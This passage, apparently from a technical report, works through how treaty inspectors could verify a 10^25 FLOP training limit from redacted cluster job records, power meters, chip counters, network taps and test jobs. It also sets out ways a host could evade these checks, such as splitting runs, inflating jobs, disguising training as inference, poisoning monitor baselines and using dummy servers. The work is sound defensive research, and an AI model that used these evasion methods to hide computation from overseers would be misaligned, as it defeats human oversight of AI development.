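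| Utilisation | FLOP performed by the 30-day job | Chip-hours a run needs to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 × 10^24 | 13.9 million |
| 40% | 8.5 × 10^24 | 6.9 million |
| 47% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 5.9 million |
| 60% | 1.27 × 10^25 | 4.6 million |
| 100% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 million |

The job crosses the limit at about 47 per cent, so inspectors can't tell from this record alone whether it complied.

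### Theoretical and empirical estimates

Heim and colleagues distinguish between theoretical and empirical estimates of computation. A theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' rated speed by the time the customer held them and an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the hardware, such as the number of instructions a chip executed, the amount of data it moved to and from memory, or the power it drew. Power readings need careful calibration, because consumption doesn't rise in proportion to computation.

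An allocation alone gives only an upper bound on a job's computation. The 30-day job can't have performed more than 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it might have performed almost none. Inspectors can therefore use an allocation to rule out a violation but not to prove one. Any job below 2.8 million chip-hours is too small to reach the limit by itself, however efficient its software. Heim and colleagues note that even empirical measurements give an upper bound, because some of the operations a chip performed may have belonged to other work.

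The same reasoning applies to customers. The example cluster's capacity is 43.2 million chip-hours, so at most 15 customers can have used 2.8 million each. Inspectors can exclude the others, unless several of them were working on the same run.

The bound is valid only if inspectors use the right peak rate, and a chip can have several, because it calculates faster with less precise numbers. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 Nvidia H100s and rates each chip at 1,979 trillion operations per second, its peak with 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit peak is about half that. In a benchmark that trained a model on 256 of the chips, each chip averaged 757 trillion operations per second, 38 per cent of the 8-bit peak but 77 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Inspectors who took the 16-bit peak and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would have counted only about half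 the operations. The agreement should list a peak rate for each chip model and state whether operations count equally at every level of precision.

### What utilisation to assume

Konishi and colleagues ran the same benchmark and achieved 41 per cent utilisation on 512 GPUs and 36 per cent on 768. At those rates, the example job would have performed between 7.6 and 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the limit. But their runs lasted less than two hours, whereas a developer has weeks to improve utilisation during a long run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, followed a job on 1,000 GPUs for ten days, and its utilisation rose as engineers tuned the software and restarted the job.

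In Avellar and Grunewald's audit, a default utilisation near the average would suit an export regulator that wants a fair total for each customer. It would suit treaty inspectors less, because a host that knew the default was 40 per cent could run a job of just under 6.9 million chip-hours at 60 per cent and perform almost 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. To decide which jobs to examine further, inspectors should set the default at the highest rate a skilled developer could plausibly sustain. If both sides agreed on 60 per cent, inspectors would look more closely at any job above 4.6 million chip-hours, including the example job.

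The average usage reading in the redacted record can narrow the range only from above. On SAKURAONE, jobs that used 17 to 32 nodes kept their GPUs busy for a median of 98.4 per cent of the time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of Shanghai AI Lab's two clusters, found median busy readings of 97 and 99 per cent, but a median of only about 40 per cent on a finer measure of how much of each chip was active. A reading of 99 per cent is therefore compatible with a utilisation of 40 or 60 per cent.

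A low reading is more useful, because a chip does no arithmetic while it is idle. If the example job's chips were busy only 20 per cent of the time, the job can't have performed more than 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Any reading below 47 per cent would clear the job, provided nobody had falsified it. Low readings do occur in practice. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found that the median for jobs on more than 512 GPUs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, was about 20 per cent, possibly because the chips spent long periods waiting for one another.

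### Why one run often has many records

Failures break up large runs even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of Slurm records from two Meta clusters with 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand node-days and the smaller had 2.3. At those rates, the example job's 1,024 nodes would have between 70 and 200 failures in 30 days.

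The number of scheduler records for one training run depends on the site. Meta's clusters automatically requeue a job under the same number after a failed health check, and one 1,024-GPU job was requeued 35 times. They also stop every job after seven days, so a 30-day run would need at least five jobs. Kokolis and colleagues had to group jobs into "job runs" to study long training, and jobs in the same run sometimes had different numbers. ByteDance's system, by contrast, can restart training without rescheduling the whole job, and it keeps spare machines ready. Wan and colleagues followed a 1,000-GPU job that restarts split into 28 separate runs in ten days, but a scheduler could record work like this as one long job.

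Job statistics also depend on what counts as a job. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared records from the Chinese company SenseTime with an older set from Microsoft, which combined repeated attempts into one job. Counting each attempt separately reduced Microsoft's average job length from 7.9 hours to 4.8. One job had taken about 60 days over three attempts, of which the successful one took about 25 days. Inspectors should ask whether a recorded duration includes failed attempts and the gaps between attempts.

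A job marked "cancelled" in the outcome field may be a successful training run. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5 per cent of GPU time. Engineers there set a high maximum number of training steps and stopped the job when the model was no longer improving. Inspectors therefore shouldn't dismiss cancelled jobs as abandoned work.

### Linking the parts of a divided run

A host or customer could also divide a run to avoid the limit. Suppose four jobs each hold 2,048 accelerators for the same 30 days. Each could perform at most 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the peak rate, so inspectors who looked at them separately would clear all four. But if the jobs were training one model together, they would have used the same 5.9 million chip-hours as the original job. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, which means breaking up a large payment to avoid a report to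 the regulator.

If the four jobs share a customer label, inspectors can apply the formula to their total. They can also add up the accelerators the customer held at any one time. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the computing power a customer has at one time as well as its total use, because the customer may have enough power to cross a threshold before any one provider's total reaches it. In the example, 1,286 accelerators at peak for 90 days would reach the limit, as would about 3,200 at 40 per cent of peak. A customer that held 4,000 throughout August would deserve attention even if its total were still low.

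If the four jobs have different labels, inspectors need evidence from the times and machines. Accelerators in a training run usually exchange results at every step, so a failure in one part of the run stops the rest. Four records from one run would show interruptions at the same moments.

Suppose two unrelated jobs each stop ten times in 30 days, at random. The chance that a stop in one job falls in the same minute as a stop in the other is about 1 in 430. Several hundred jobs form tens of thousands of pairs, so inspectors who compared them all would find some matches by chance. Three matches between the same two jobs would be very unlikely to occur by chance, though a faulty switch or planned maintenance could stop unrelated jobs together. The node-state history should show whether that happened.

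This check depends on precise times. If the host rounded them to the hour, two unrelated jobs would have about a 1 in 8 chance of at least one match. If it rounded them to the day, two unrelated jobs would match three times on average, and the check would be useless. The check also fails if the software restarts training inside the existing allocation, because the scheduler may then record no interruption.

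Running on neighbouring machines is weaker evidence that jobs are parts of one run. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) describes a scheduler that tries to place a job's GPUs close together on the network, and Meta's does the same. Someone who divided a run into several jobs would also want them close together. But on a full cluster, unrelated jobs also run on neighbouring machines, and one of Konishi and colleagues' benchmark runs spanned two separate sections of the network. Random node labels hide the layout completely, but the host could restore some of the information by adding a code to each label for the group of nodes that share a set of switches.

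When a run is divided into consecutive jobs, inspectors can look for a new job that starts on the same nodes soon after another ends. If the scheduler picked nodes at random, two 256-node jobs in a cluster of 2,500 nodes would have about 26 in common, so an overlap of 240 would suggest a continuation. However, a busy scheduler often gives newly free nodes to the next job in the queue, even if it is unrelated, so inspectors should look for the pattern to repeat. A real continuation can also run on different nodes, as when Meta's system restarts a job after a failure and moves it to avoid faulty hardware.

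| How the run is divided | What could link the parts | Redactions that would defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Several jobs for one customer | Shared customer label | No labels, or a separate label for each account |
| Simultaneous jobs under different customers | Matching starts, stops and restarts; neighbouring nodes | Times rounded to hours or days; node labels that hide the layout |
| Consecutive jobs under different customers | A short gap, then a start on mostly the same nodes | New node labels for each job; coarse times |
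| Jobs at different sites | Shared label; matching interruptions | A separate label key for each site; times from different or unstated starting points |
| Jobs in different periods | A label that continues into the next period; the true start date | New labels each period; dates cut off at the period's boundaries |

Dividing a run between sites removes the evidence from neighbouring and reused machines. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. To keep each part of such a run below a threshold set just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers, which would be hard to arrange without someone noticing. This is much less reassuring when a state is helping the developer, because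 the state could order its data centres to cooperate. The data centres would still need to exchange data over slower connections, which would probably make training less efficient.

A run can also continue from one quarter into the next. The example agreement limits each run rather than each quarter, so once inspectors have the job's true start date, they would have to add the earlier chip-hours to the customer's total.

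### What real clusters' records show

Searching for links among tens of thousands of jobs would take a long time, but only a small share of the jobs matter. In every cluster in the table, large jobs used most of the GPU time, even though small jobs were the most common.

| Cluster and dates of records | GPUs | Small or short jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime's Helios, 2020 | 6,416 in four clusters | Single-GPU jobs: over 50% of GPU jobs, 3–12% of GPU time | Eight GPUs or more: under 10% of jobs, about 60% of GPU time |
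| Shanghai AI Lab's Seren, 2023 | 2,288 | Single-GPU jobs: under 2% of GPU time | Pretraining: 0.9% of jobs, 69.5% of GPU time |
| Shanghai AI Lab's Kalos, 2023 | 2,416 | Evaluation: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of GPU time | Pretraining: 3.2% of jobs, 94.0% of GPU time |
| Meta's RSC-1, 2023–24 | 16,000 | Less than one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of GPU time | 256 GPUs or more: over 66% of GPU time |
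| SAKURAONE, early 2025 | 800 | One node: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of GPU time | 17 nodes or more: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of GPU time |

On SAKURAONE, jobs of up to four nodes made up 86.4 per cent of all jobs but used 4.6 per cent of GPU time. Another tenth of jobs, on 5 to 16 nodes, used about 22 per cent of GPU time.

Reports from larger operators suggest how many records inspectors might receive. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 language-model training jobs at ByteDance in three months. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, recorded more than 28,000 jobs on one cluster in a week. Those jobs requested over 700,000 GPUs in total, or about 25 each. One ByteDance training job held 9,600 GPUs for three months. That is roughly 20 million chip-hours, about three times what a run at the example limit needs at 40 per cent utilisation.

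Inspectors of the example cluster could start with jobs above 69,000 chip-hours, a hundredth of what a run at the limit needs. The cluster has capacity for only about 620 jobs of that size. To stay below it, a host would have to split a forbidden run into more than a hundred jobs, which would also distort the cluster's usual pattern of jobs. If single-node jobs normally used 1.8 per cent of capacity, as on SAKURAONE, they would take about 780,000 chip-hours. Disguising a run at the limit as single-node jobs would raise that total almost tenfold.

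Earlier periods on the same cluster are the best comparison, because normal patterns vary widely between clusters. In an Alibaba cluster from 2020, which the Shanghai study uses for comparison, single-GPU jobs took over 68 per cent of GPU time. The pattern can also change within a single project. The SAKURAONE records come from a team that adapted language models for Japanese medicine. The team ran its largest jobs from mid-January to early March 2025, and medium-sized jobs became more common from mid-February as it refined the models.

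### Whether size and duration reveal a job's purpose

In the Shanghai data, evaluation jobs typically needed fewer than four GPUs, while pretraining jobs often needed more than a hundred. The researchers sorted the jobs by the division that submitted them and by other details, such as the job name, before comparing their sizes. The figures therefore don't show that inspectors could recognise pretraining by size alone. The agreed redactions remove the job names, and customer labels don't show which division submitted a job.

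Inferring a job's type from its size is less reliable. Debugging jobs at Shanghai ranged from a few GPUs to very many. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* examined 3,079 pretraining jobs from early 2024 and found that only 31.7 per cent used at least 256 GPUs and 3.6 per cent used at least 5,000. A rule that treated jobs below 256 GPUs as harmless would have missed about two-thirds of these jobs, although most of those missed were probably too small to matter to the example agreement.

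A job's duration is even less informative. Fewer than 5 per cent of jobs in the Shanghai clusters lasted more than a day, partly because pretraining often failed. But some large jobs run much longer without a break. On SAKURAONE, 13.6 per cent of jobs on 17 to 32 nodes lasted more than a week.

Job and user names contain a lot of information about how much GPU time a job will need. Hu and colleagues used them in a scheduler they built for SenseTime, which predicted the GPU time of each new job. It looked for earlier jobs by the same user with similar names and combined their durations with a prediction from a machine-learning model, which also used details such as the submission time. If the user had no similar jobs, the scheduler replaced those durations with the average for that user's jobs on the same number of GPUs. For a new user, it used the average for all jobs of that size. Inspectors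 have neither job names nor user names, so they would have to make similarly rough comparisons.

Researchers have had more success with measurements from the hardware. Heim and colleagues cite a program that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using readings from the MIT cluster whose Slurm records Samsi and colleagues released. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in commercial data centres, because the researchers produced most of the labelled examples themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even if it did, it would misclassify about 31, or 5 per cent, of the example cluster's 620 largest jobs.

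Newer data cover more models but still involve small jobs. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides labelled power readings from GPUs that were refining or running models in families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Its main collection used four GPUs at a time, far fewer than 8,192. Network traffic may be more useful on large clusters. *LLMPrism* (2025) analysed one minute of traffic between 2,880 GPUs and identified which belonged to each of 19 training jobs. The jobs' owners confirmed the result. Inspectors could use a similar method to test whether four customers' jobs were really one run. This requires far more access than job records do and belongs with the physical checks on the host's account.

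### Large-scale inference

A company serving a popular model may hold thousands of accelerators for months. In the redacted record, this service could have the same size, duration and busy reading as a training run, and only the declared type would distinguish them. The published records don't show how often inspectors would confuse the two. Shanghai AI Lab served its models from a separate cluster, which the study excluded. The SAKURAONE records cover a single development project, and the cluster in the stragglers study was for training only.

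Inspectors may still find clues in how a service starts and grows. An operator can run a service as many independent copies of a model, each on a few nodes, and add or remove copies as demand changes. A declared service would look more like training if it held exactly 8,192 accelerators throughout and one failed node interrupted the whole allocation. Some services do keep a fixed number of machines, so this pattern would only be a reason to ask questions. The host could also imitate a service's usual pattern by dividing a training run into small allocations, although simultaneous interruptions might reveal the run.

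Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to have a fairly constant rate of computation and little traffic with the outside world. A service that answers users would send and receive data throughout the day. A job record shows neither pattern, and averaging the usage readings removes any daily rhythm. The host could instead supply hourly averages of usage for declared services above 2.8 million chip-hours. This would reveal more about its customers' business but affect at most 15 jobs.

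Inspectors can start by counting all of a customer's jobs as training. If the total is still below 2.8 million chip-hours, the jobs' actual types don't matter, provided the customer wasn't sharing a training run with others. If the total is higher, the declared types could decide whether the customer complied, so inspectors can't accept them without other evidence.

### Reinforcement learning and training in stages

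Reinforcement learning can combine inference and training in one project. The model produces many attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can run these steps on separate groups of accelerators, and a scheduler may record them as different jobs.

Suppose Northlake used 6,144 accelerators to produce attempts and 2,048 to adjust the model over the same 30 days. The records might show an inference job of 4.4 million chip-hours and a training job of 1.5 million. The training job alone could not reach the limit, even at the peak rate. The two jobs together could perform up to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so Northlake's compliance could depend on whether the agreement counts the computation used to produce attempts. Inspectors would also need separate utilisation figures for the two jobs, because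 generating text usually achieves a much smaller share of a chip's peak rate than training does.

Other projects put both parts in one allocation and let a program such as Ray divide the machines between them. If the agreement counted only the adjustments to the model, inspectors would need that program's records.

Ordinary pretraining has stages too. Wan and colleagues describe a small trial, then full-scale training on general text, then training on more specialised data and longer documents. The number of machines can change between stages, and engineers stop the job to install new code. Inspectors could therefore see a small job, a very large one and several of intermediate size, all for one model. A shared customer label would show that the jobs belonged to the same company, but not whether it was training one model or several. It is safest to assume that all of a customer's training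 belongs to one run until the host shows otherwise.

Some of a model's training may not appear in the cluster's records. The SAKURAONE team started from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained on other machines, so the cluster's records include the extra training but not the original training. If the agreement counted all the computation behind a model, a modest job that started from a large existing model could exceed the limit, and the host would have to declare the starting model and the amount of computation used to train it.

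## Testing whether the records are true and complete

The calculations so far assume that the host recorded its jobs honestly. Commitments can't show whether it did, so inspectors need evidence from sources other than the host's scheduler. The table lists five ways to hide a forbidden run and the evidence that might expose each one.

| Falsification | What the records show | Evidence that would expose it |
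|---|---|---|
| Omitted job | Idle accelerators | Power draw or network traffic from machines that should be quiet |
| Machines marked broken | Long repairs | Power draw, a visit to the nodes, or too few spare parts for the repairs claimed |
| Inflated job | A small job that held far more accelerators than it used | A re-run of part of the job, which shows how much computation it needed |
| False job type | Training recorded as inference | The electrical pattern of training, or little traffic with users |
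| Second scheduler | One long allocation, or machines missing from Slurm | The other scheduler's records, a count of the machines, or several patterns of activity in one allocation |

A host can hide computation by overstating how many accelerators a job used. Unlike omitted jobs and invented repairs, this leaves no accelerators recorded as doing no work, so inspectors have no gap to investigate. Suppose Northlake's 30-day job used 1,024 accelerators and the host recorded 8,192. The other 7,168 would be free for other work for 30 days, which is 5.2 million chip-hours. At 60 per cent utilisation, that is enough to exceed the limit of 10^25 FLOP, and the records would still add up.

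### How much unexplained time is too much

Compute accounting is the main defence against all five. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal version, in which a developer has every workload verified and shows that the workloads' FLOP add up to the total capacity of its data centres.

In practice, the total will fall short, and inspectors have to decide whether the shortfall could hide a violation. They should treat time as explained only if evidence from outside the scheduler supports the record. For the example cluster, the account might look like this:

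| Use of the accelerators | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs supported by the inspectors' tests | 33.7 million | 78% |
| Idle time confirmed by power readings | 3.0 million | 7% |
| Repairs confirmed by visits | 1.3 million | 3% |
| Unexplained | 5.2 million | 12% |

At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million chip-hours, or 16.1 per cent of capacity, which is more than the 12 per cent left unexplained. At 60 per cent it needs only 4.6 million, or 10.7 per cent, and would fit. Inspectors can therefore rule out the run only if utilisation is below about 54 per cent, which is uncomfortably close to what skilled developers achieve.

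Inspectors should use the higher figure, as they would when screening declared jobs. To avoid assuming anything about utilisation, they would have to reduce the unexplained share below 6.4 per cent, because even a run at the chips' peak rate needs that much.

Inspectors also have to add up the unexplained time across successive inspections, and across sites inspected at the same time. If 5 per cent of the cluster's capacity went unexplained in each of three quarters, the host would have had 6.5 million chip-hours in total, even though each quarter looked safe by itself. The timing matters too, because a few scattered minutes on every node would be hard to use for training, whereas 2,400 accelerators that went unexplained for the same 90 days could have run one large job.

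### Three ways to explain the time

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to work out how much of a cluster's use is accounted for by the declared jobs. Two of them depend on the difference between model operations, which count each calculation once, and hardware operations, which also count repeats. Calculations are repeated because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later.

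| Method | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient execution | Chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × highest plausible utilisation) | An honest but inefficient host can't explain all its time |
| Estimate operations from power | Total operations = power × operations per unit of energy, summed over time. Operations explained = declared model operations × ratio of hardware to model operations | The energy needed for one operation varies with the work and the chip |
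| Match physical signatures | Chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the power or traffic pattern expected of a verified job | A host might imitate the pattern |

**Assuming efficient execution.** Inspectors estimate the fewest chip-hours the declared work could have taken and treat any beyond that as unexplained. Suppose the example job performed 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If inspectors assume that a skilled developer could have reached 60 per cent, the work accounts for only 3.9 million of the job's 5.9 million chip-hours. The other 2 million count against the host, even though it did nothing wrong.

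The inflated version of the job would leave a much larger gap, with the work of 1,024 accelerators accounting for about 490,000 chip-hours and 5.4 million left unexplained.

The hard part is choosing the highest plausible utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They suggest starting from rates that developers have achieved on similar jobs. Inspectors could also help an inefficient host to improve its software, though that would mean giving technology to a rival.

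**Estimating operations from power.** This method converts the electricity the chips used into an estimate of the operations they performed. The conversion depends on the precision of the numbers, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed and the cooling. The weather can also affect it. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day while training Llama 3.

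The same power reading may fit several kinds of work, so a host could declare less work than it did. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first can perform 100 operations of type A or 200 of type B, and the second can perform 200 of type A or 100 of type B. The host runs type B on the first and type A on the second, for 400 operations in total, but declares the reverse, for a total of 200. The declaration matches the electricity used but hides half of the work. Inspectors could reject it, because no sensible operator would assign the work so inefficiently.

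An operator could also hide computation by claiming that it was repeated calculations. If the agreement let hardware operations exceed model operations by a third, the operator could attribute an extra 2.8 × 10^24 operations to the example job, even if its software repeated nothing. Four such jobs would be enough to hide a run at the limit. Forbidding repeats would prevent this but make training much less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally has no repeats.

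**Matching physical signatures.** Inspectors record the pattern of power or network traffic that a verified job produces, then count the chip-hours that match it, without needing to know the job's utilisation. However, a host might find a way to do the same job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, and use the saved time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest testing whether this is possible.

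The first two methods also require inspectors to check how many operations the declared work involved. A host could exaggerate the number by declaring the same job several times, by submitting code full of calculations that it never ran, or by declaring inference whose answers it could predict with little compute. Inspectors can search for duplicates and ask for intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the padded code the hardest of these to detect.

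### Counting the accelerators

All these calculations start from the number of accelerators in the cluster. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the operator supply a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks before a visit, and that inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list.

The 2026 indictment over dummy servers shows why a matching serial number isn't enough to verify a server. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of dummies. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing this. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

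A treaty host could use the same trick to move working accelerators to a secret site. It could list the dummies left behind as idle, or write job records for them that would pass every check on the file. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering with labels and to test whether the equipment works. A dummy also draws no power and can't run a job.

Extra machines outside Slurm are also a danger, because 300 more nodes would supply 5.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, as much as all the unexplained time in the example. To find them, inspectors would need access to every room that could hold servers. They should also compare the building's power supply and cooling with what 2,500 nodes require, and look for the hidden cables and unmetered generators that Baker and colleagues warn about.

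### What power readings can show

The simplest use of a power meter is to tell working machines from idle ones. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting meters to the units that distribute power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to protect them. Inspectors would read the meters on site under the host's supervision, and the host could examine a random sample of them for hidden functions. Readings need to be frequent or unpredictably timed, so that the host can't slow its machines just before each one.

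Suppose an idle node draws 2 kilowatts and a busy node draws 10. A hidden run that reached the limit at 40 per cent utilisation would occupy about 400 nodes for all 90 days. If the host had listed those nodes as idle or broken, they would draw 3.2 megawatts more than expected, in a cluster that draws 25 megawatts when every node is busy. Meters on individual servers would show this clearly, but a single meter for the building might not, since cooling and other equipment also use power.

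Finer measurements can help test the declared job type. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. With three of the disguises, the software detected at least 99 per cent of the training, even though it had been given no earlier examples of the disguise being tested. Kimpson reports that detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent when the researchers diluted a lightweight form of training with other work. A second test, which looked for each update to the model, raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

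Kimpson's own experiment tested physical signatures, also on one H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and set it to raise an alarm when the electrical current no longer resembled any of these. The model detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

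It also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. On 20,000 accelerators, that rate would produce about 2,300 an hour. But a forbidden run needs thousands of accelerators, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for the same change on hundreds of chips at once. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and fitted on one chip, and nobody has shown that the method works on a job spread over a thousand nodes.

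The host could also tamper with the recordings of permitted work that inspectors use for comparison. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold stopped the monitor from detecting one disguise, in which training shared the chip with inference. The monitor did not raise an alarm during permitted work, so inspectors would have had no reason to suspect it. An innocent omission may be easier to spot. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

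*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers what someone could learn by metering a whole data centre's power draw from outside. Training repeats the same steps, which gives its power draw a rhythm, and the paper's detector follows that rhythm as it drifts. The researchers tested it on simulated readings. Their model assumes one dominant workload over a background of smaller ones, which may not describe a cluster with many large customers.

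### Counters inside the chips

Accelerators have counters and sensors that record much of their activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such readings to train a classifier. The data covered 93 training programs, 59 of which the researchers had disguised as something else, 40 inference programs, and 19 programs that involved no machine learning. An earlier tool that identified inference workloads from more detailed counters added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent overhead, which would make it useless for constant monitoring.

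Counters could show that most of an inflated job's accelerators did no work, or that a machine listed as broken was busy. But the host's own software normally reads the counters, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that someone could fake or replay the readings from Nvidia's standard monitoring interface. Inspectors should compare these readings with those from outside power meters and investigate any disagreement.

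Inspectors can place more trust in counters on machines they control. If they re-run part of a declared job on such a machine, the counters can show how many operations that part took, which inspectors need to know for compute accounting.

### Network taps and the manifest

In Cankaya's design for checking AI data centres, the host states in a manifest what its machines did and which network traffic belonged to each piece of work. Inspectors treat the manifest as untrusted and test it against traffic that network taps have already copied and hashed, so the host can't invent traffic later to fit its claims.

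Job records could have the same status. The scheduler's file would be the host's claim about the cluster, and inspectors would test it as follows:

1. Taps send inspectors hashes of the traffic to and from each node, while the host stores the traffic itself.
2. The host commits to its job records as usual.
3. Inspectors choose a node and a minute at random, such as n1733 at 14:05 on 19 July. The records say that the node was running job 13094, a training job.
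4. The host delivers the stored traffic to a secure room in its own building, along with the software, model and data needed to repeat part of the calculation.
5. Computers that each side trusts check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the results. They tell inspectors only whether the record was correct.

If the records listed n1733 as idle, its traffic should contain no sign of a computation. If they listed it as answering users' questions, the traffic should contain the questions and answers.

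Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because small rounding differences can change the result. Cankaya would have the host record the chip model, the exact version of the AI model, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. The computer that repeats the calculation never receives the host's answer, so it can't copy that answer. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work between two neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. A host might join pieces of different runs and present them as one run. Random samples would probably miss the few joins, so Baker and colleagues also recommend checking every piece with tests that need little computation.

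The position of the taps determines what inspectors can test. Cankaya would normally put them on the links that connect a group of machines to the outside, where they capture prompts and answers. The accelerators in a training run mostly communicate with one another, so the node-by-node test above would need taps on the cluster's internal network. The internal links carry far more data, and Cankaya expects inspectors would have to sample it.

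*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for taps on the outer links. Its gateway removes places where a host could hide messages, such as spare fields in data packets and the timing between packets, then hashes the contents. The researchers have simulated the gateway in Python but not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100 gigabits per second on a typical link at the edge of a data centre. They note that other engineers have built separate devices that clean traffic at that speed.

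Their other figures are estimates. Storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take at most 1,260 petabytes and cost about €22.5 million in hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. A more serious problem is that a host could hide data in small variations in the answers its models give to users. With 200,000 GPUs, it could send out about 40 megabits per second, or a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would need about 23 days, well within the inspection period. These are worst cases, in which every chip is serving users and the host controls all the answers. The researchers expect that exact replay would close most of this channel.

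Taps on the outer links would make it harder for a host to get a forbidden model out of the building, but they wouldn't stop the host from training the model or using it inside.

### Contradictions within the records

Inspectors can also run quick checks on the redacted file. No accelerator should appear in two jobs at once unless the site uses time-slicing, and no node should have more than 2,160 hours of work in 90 days. A job shouldn't hold a node while the repair history lists it as broken. When a power or network fault hits a rack, every job on it should show some effect.

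Hardware failures help test the records because a host can't easily avoid them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, the example job would have had about 118 failures in 30 days. Software can keep a job going through a failure, so one unbroken job record isn't suspicious by itself. But the repair history should show nodes breaking down and returning to service. If it shows no breakdowns for that month, the job may not have run on 8,192 accelerators.

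A hidden run of 6.9 million chip-hours would have about 139 failures, many of them on machines that the host had listed as idle. The host would have to leave those repairs out of the repair history while still ordering parts and sending technicians. Inspectors could compare the history with purchase orders, returned parts and the technicians' own logs.

Invented repairs would also stand out. At the failure rate that Kokolis and colleagues reported for Meta's larger research cluster, the example cluster would have about 1,460 failures in 90 days. To pass off 400 nodes as out of service for the whole period, the host would have to claim that repairs took nearly 25 days on average. It could claim shorter repairs by inventing more failures, but it would then need more spare parts to match.

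These checks work best against a careless host. A program could generate false records that obeyed every rule and included a realistic number of faults. But the invented faults would still have to match power readings and paperwork that the program didn't control.

### Jobs that inspectors submit themselves

Inspectors can test the log by running a job whose details they already know. For example, they might run a small training job on 64 eight-chip nodes for two hours, which would use 1,024 chip-hours. They could then check that its records entered the log on time with the correct nodes and duration, and that the job used as much power as expected. If the log showed only 32 nodes, they would know that something was wrong with the logging.

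Test jobs can also show whether a monitor still works. In one of Kimpson's faulty set-ups, the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training, compared with 100 per cent when it was working. But after Kimpson added the 90 seconds of training to the comparison recordings, the monitor missed disguised training while still flagging over 99 per cent of ordinary training. Inspectors should therefore include disguised training among their test jobs.

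A host could record the inspectors' jobs perfectly and omit its own. Lin and Zhang account for this risk in their proposed market for computing power. The market gives each new machine tasks with known answers to find out what it can do, then relies on audits that the owner can't predict to catch later cheating. Inspectors could make their own tests harder to recognise by submitting some through ordinary customers' accounts, if the agreement allowed it.

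Tests on supposedly idle machines don't depend on secrecy. Inspectors could choose 30 idle nodes at random and ask the host to start a job on them within a few minutes. Dummy servers would fail this test. If a hidden run were using the nodes, the host would have to stop it or move it, and the power readings should show the interruption. Running the test for an hour on 30 nodes would use only 240 chip-hours.

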